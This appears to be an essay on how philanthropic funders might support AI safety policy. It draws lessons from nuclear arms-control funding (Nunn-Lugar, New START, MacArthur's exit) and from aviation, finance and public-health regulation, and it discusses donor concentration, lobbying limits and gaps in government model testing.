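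Both assumptions seem to hold for AI. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within fifteen months, so a policy that only one party wants may not last. Opinion in Congress has not divided neatly by party. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, both gave their views at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting.

Donors will find trust harder to build because AI companies are also paying for attention. A charity that uses the tax code's spending test can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, while AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in 2026. Nuclear campaigners also faced heavy lobbying by weapons companies, but that industry stood to gain from New START, which came with more money for weapons laboratories and factories. An AI company may gain nothing from a rule that delays its next product.

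Muehlhauser thinks free-market economics may have succeeded mainly because its policies benefited big business, which then paid to spread them. Advocates of rules that cost large companies money cannot count on such allies. But AI companies disagree with one another about regulation, and a legislator who wants stronger safeguards can already point to a leading developer that supports them. Charities can also fund advice from people with no product to sell, if those advisers are open about who pays them.

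### Avoiding dependence on one funder

A funder may leave a field for reasons that have little to do with its grantees' work, and MacArthur's exit from nuclear policy showed how hard it is for a field to replace its largest funder.

AI groups face the same danger on a larger scale, because no other donor gives them anywhere near as much as Coefficient Giving. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Coefficient Giving published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, says that more donors would help to build a more effective coalition. Small gifts are unlikely to make up for the loss of such a large funder. Replacing a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025 would take about 51,000 donors, each giving the average amount that donors give to Longview's public fund.

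In *Countering the AI Arms Race*, MacArthur's president, Palfrey, also calls for donors to work together, arguing that no single funder can meet the challenges of AI, and praises long-term investment. His examples include the hundreds of millions of dollars that American foundations gave to the Global Methane Hub, a climate project, and Current AI, a $400 million foundation that MacArthur helped to launch with governments and technology companies. He does not discuss the nuclear programme that MacArthur closed, which would have been a better example.

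Having more donors does not make a group much more secure if all their money comes from the same place. Suppose an AI policy group has ten donors who each give $200,000 a year, and eight of them hold most of their wealth in AI shares. A crash in those shares could threaten $1.6 million of its $2 million budget at once. The group would be more secure with four donors who had made their money in different industries. When FTX collapsed, the nuclear field quickly lost a promised replacement for MacArthur's funding.

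Close ties between donors and AI companies date back at least to DeepMind's early days. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Peter Thiel was the lead donor to one of the first AI safety organisations when its founder introduced him to DeepMind's founders. Thiel became the company's first investor.

American conservatives learned to be wary of business money in the 1970s. They had set up regional law firms to fight government regulation, with support from local businessmen. According to Muehlhauser, those businessmen dropped their principles whenever a regulation favoured their own companies. In 1980 a report by Michael Horowitz advised the movement to depend less on business, and many conservative foundations changed their grants as a result. AI safety groups that take money from one company to campaign for regulation could face the same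 problem if the company's interests change.

### Paying for what governments cannot do

This lesson depends on donors being able to identify a real gap in what governments can do. That was difficult even at Vinca, where the State Department told NTI it had no authority to fund the clean-up, but officials later said the department could have paid.

AI regulators have a different gap. According to Founders Pledge, they have the authority to test advanced models but lack the means to test for the right risks or compare results between companies. It says the British and American testing institutes and the EU's AI Office must rely on outside expertise to carry out their basic duties. Founders Pledge has a stake in this assessment because it raises money for such work, but the shortage of specialists in government is not in dispute.

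Private money can pay for those specialists, but only the company can grant access to an unreleased model. Private money may also encourage a finance ministry to leave testing to charity. Before making such a grant, a donor could ask the agency to state in writing whether it is unable to pay or has chosen not to. The donor could also agree a date by which the government will take over the cost, as the US government did with the seismic stations after two years.

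Governments also find it hard to hold unofficial talks, and the nuclear experience with them applies to AI with one difference. A study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz summarises, found that countries needed a high degree of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because each risked exposing sensitive information. The difference is that much of the sensitive information in AI talks belongs to companies, so an engineer may need an employer's permission to say anything useful, whereas a retired general can discuss missile numbers from memory.

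### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

These lessons may only describe what a few famous successes had in common. Open Philanthropy introduced its AI grants with Nunn-Lugar because it was a success, and appeals don't open with failures, such as a treaty that the Senate ignored. Hatz reports a similar worry among scholars, who note that there has been only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it. A fair test of the lessons has to include efforts that followed the same advice and failed.

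| Effort | What funders or grantees had in place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nunn-Lugar, 1991 | A finished study and experts whom senators of both parties knew | Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8 |
| New START, 2010 | A coordinated campaign with military and religious allies | Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 |
| Test ban treaty, 2008–2014 | A treaty text and many of the same campaigners | No Senate vote |
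| MacArthur's plan for weapons-usable material, 2015–2020 | Draft treaty language, experienced grantees and contacts in government agencies | No formal negotiations |

The two failures had most of what the lessons recommend but lacked a government willing and able to act. Good preparation may therefore be necessary for success, or at least helpful, but it is not enough. Even its helpfulness is hard to prove from four cases, because the donors chose what to support and no one knows what would have happened to New START without a campaign.

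Muehlhauser also studied cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (the idea of using tiny machines to build objects atom by atom). Both fields stalled despite decades of support, much of it from philanthropists. Their advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the scientists closest to their subject, who then shut them out. Muehlhauser is unsure how much this mattered, since what the fields promised may not have been feasible anyway.

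His sample is also biased, because he picked cases partly for having good histories, and historians are unlikely to have written about a field that donors funded for five years and then abandoned. Foundations are best placed to correct this because they have records of the grants that led nowhere.

### Finance, aviation and public health

Some writers think the nuclear comparison is the wrong place to start. Their best argument is that AI is a commercial product made by private companies whose interests can conflict with the public's, and governments have long experience of regulating such companies. Regulators of commercial products also have better evidence than nuclear policymakers do. An aviation regulator can see whether a rule works because planes fly every day and sometimes crash, but nuclear wars are too rare to test nuclear policies in this way.

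*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) says that regulation and international safety rules helped make aviation more than 1,000 times safer. Better engines and navigation must also deserve much of the credit. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a part of the aviation system that AI could borrow, in which airlines operate the planes, one agency regulates them, and a separate agency investigates accidents. Without that separation, the paper argues, companies tend to suppress accident reports or regulators politicise them.

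Financial regulation offers a model for managing dangers that build up in several companies at once. After the 2008 crisis, regulators made banks hold larger reserves and tested whether they could survive a severe shock. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes similar buffers and coordinated responses for AI developers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows from epidemiology to divide the course of a type of AI incident into six phases. Officials can then start with early monitoring and move to mandatory reporting or audits as the problem spreads.

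The speed of AI development also makes these models hard to apply. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) favours lessons from aviation and clinical trials but concedes that, because AI changes rapidly, what needs testing before release keeps changing too. It adds that experts disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Aviation also became safe partly through lessons from crashes that killed hundreds of people, but learning the same way with AI could mean accepting catastrophes that kill millions.

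Aviation and finance are probably better guides than arms control for rules that a country imposes on its own companies. They help less with a rival state that might cheat, so *Beyond Training* keeps arms control as its model for technical verification. A donor could reasonably use both, for example by funding a proposal for an independent AI accident investigator, like those in aviation, and unofficial talks with Chinese experts about how each country could check the other's data centres.
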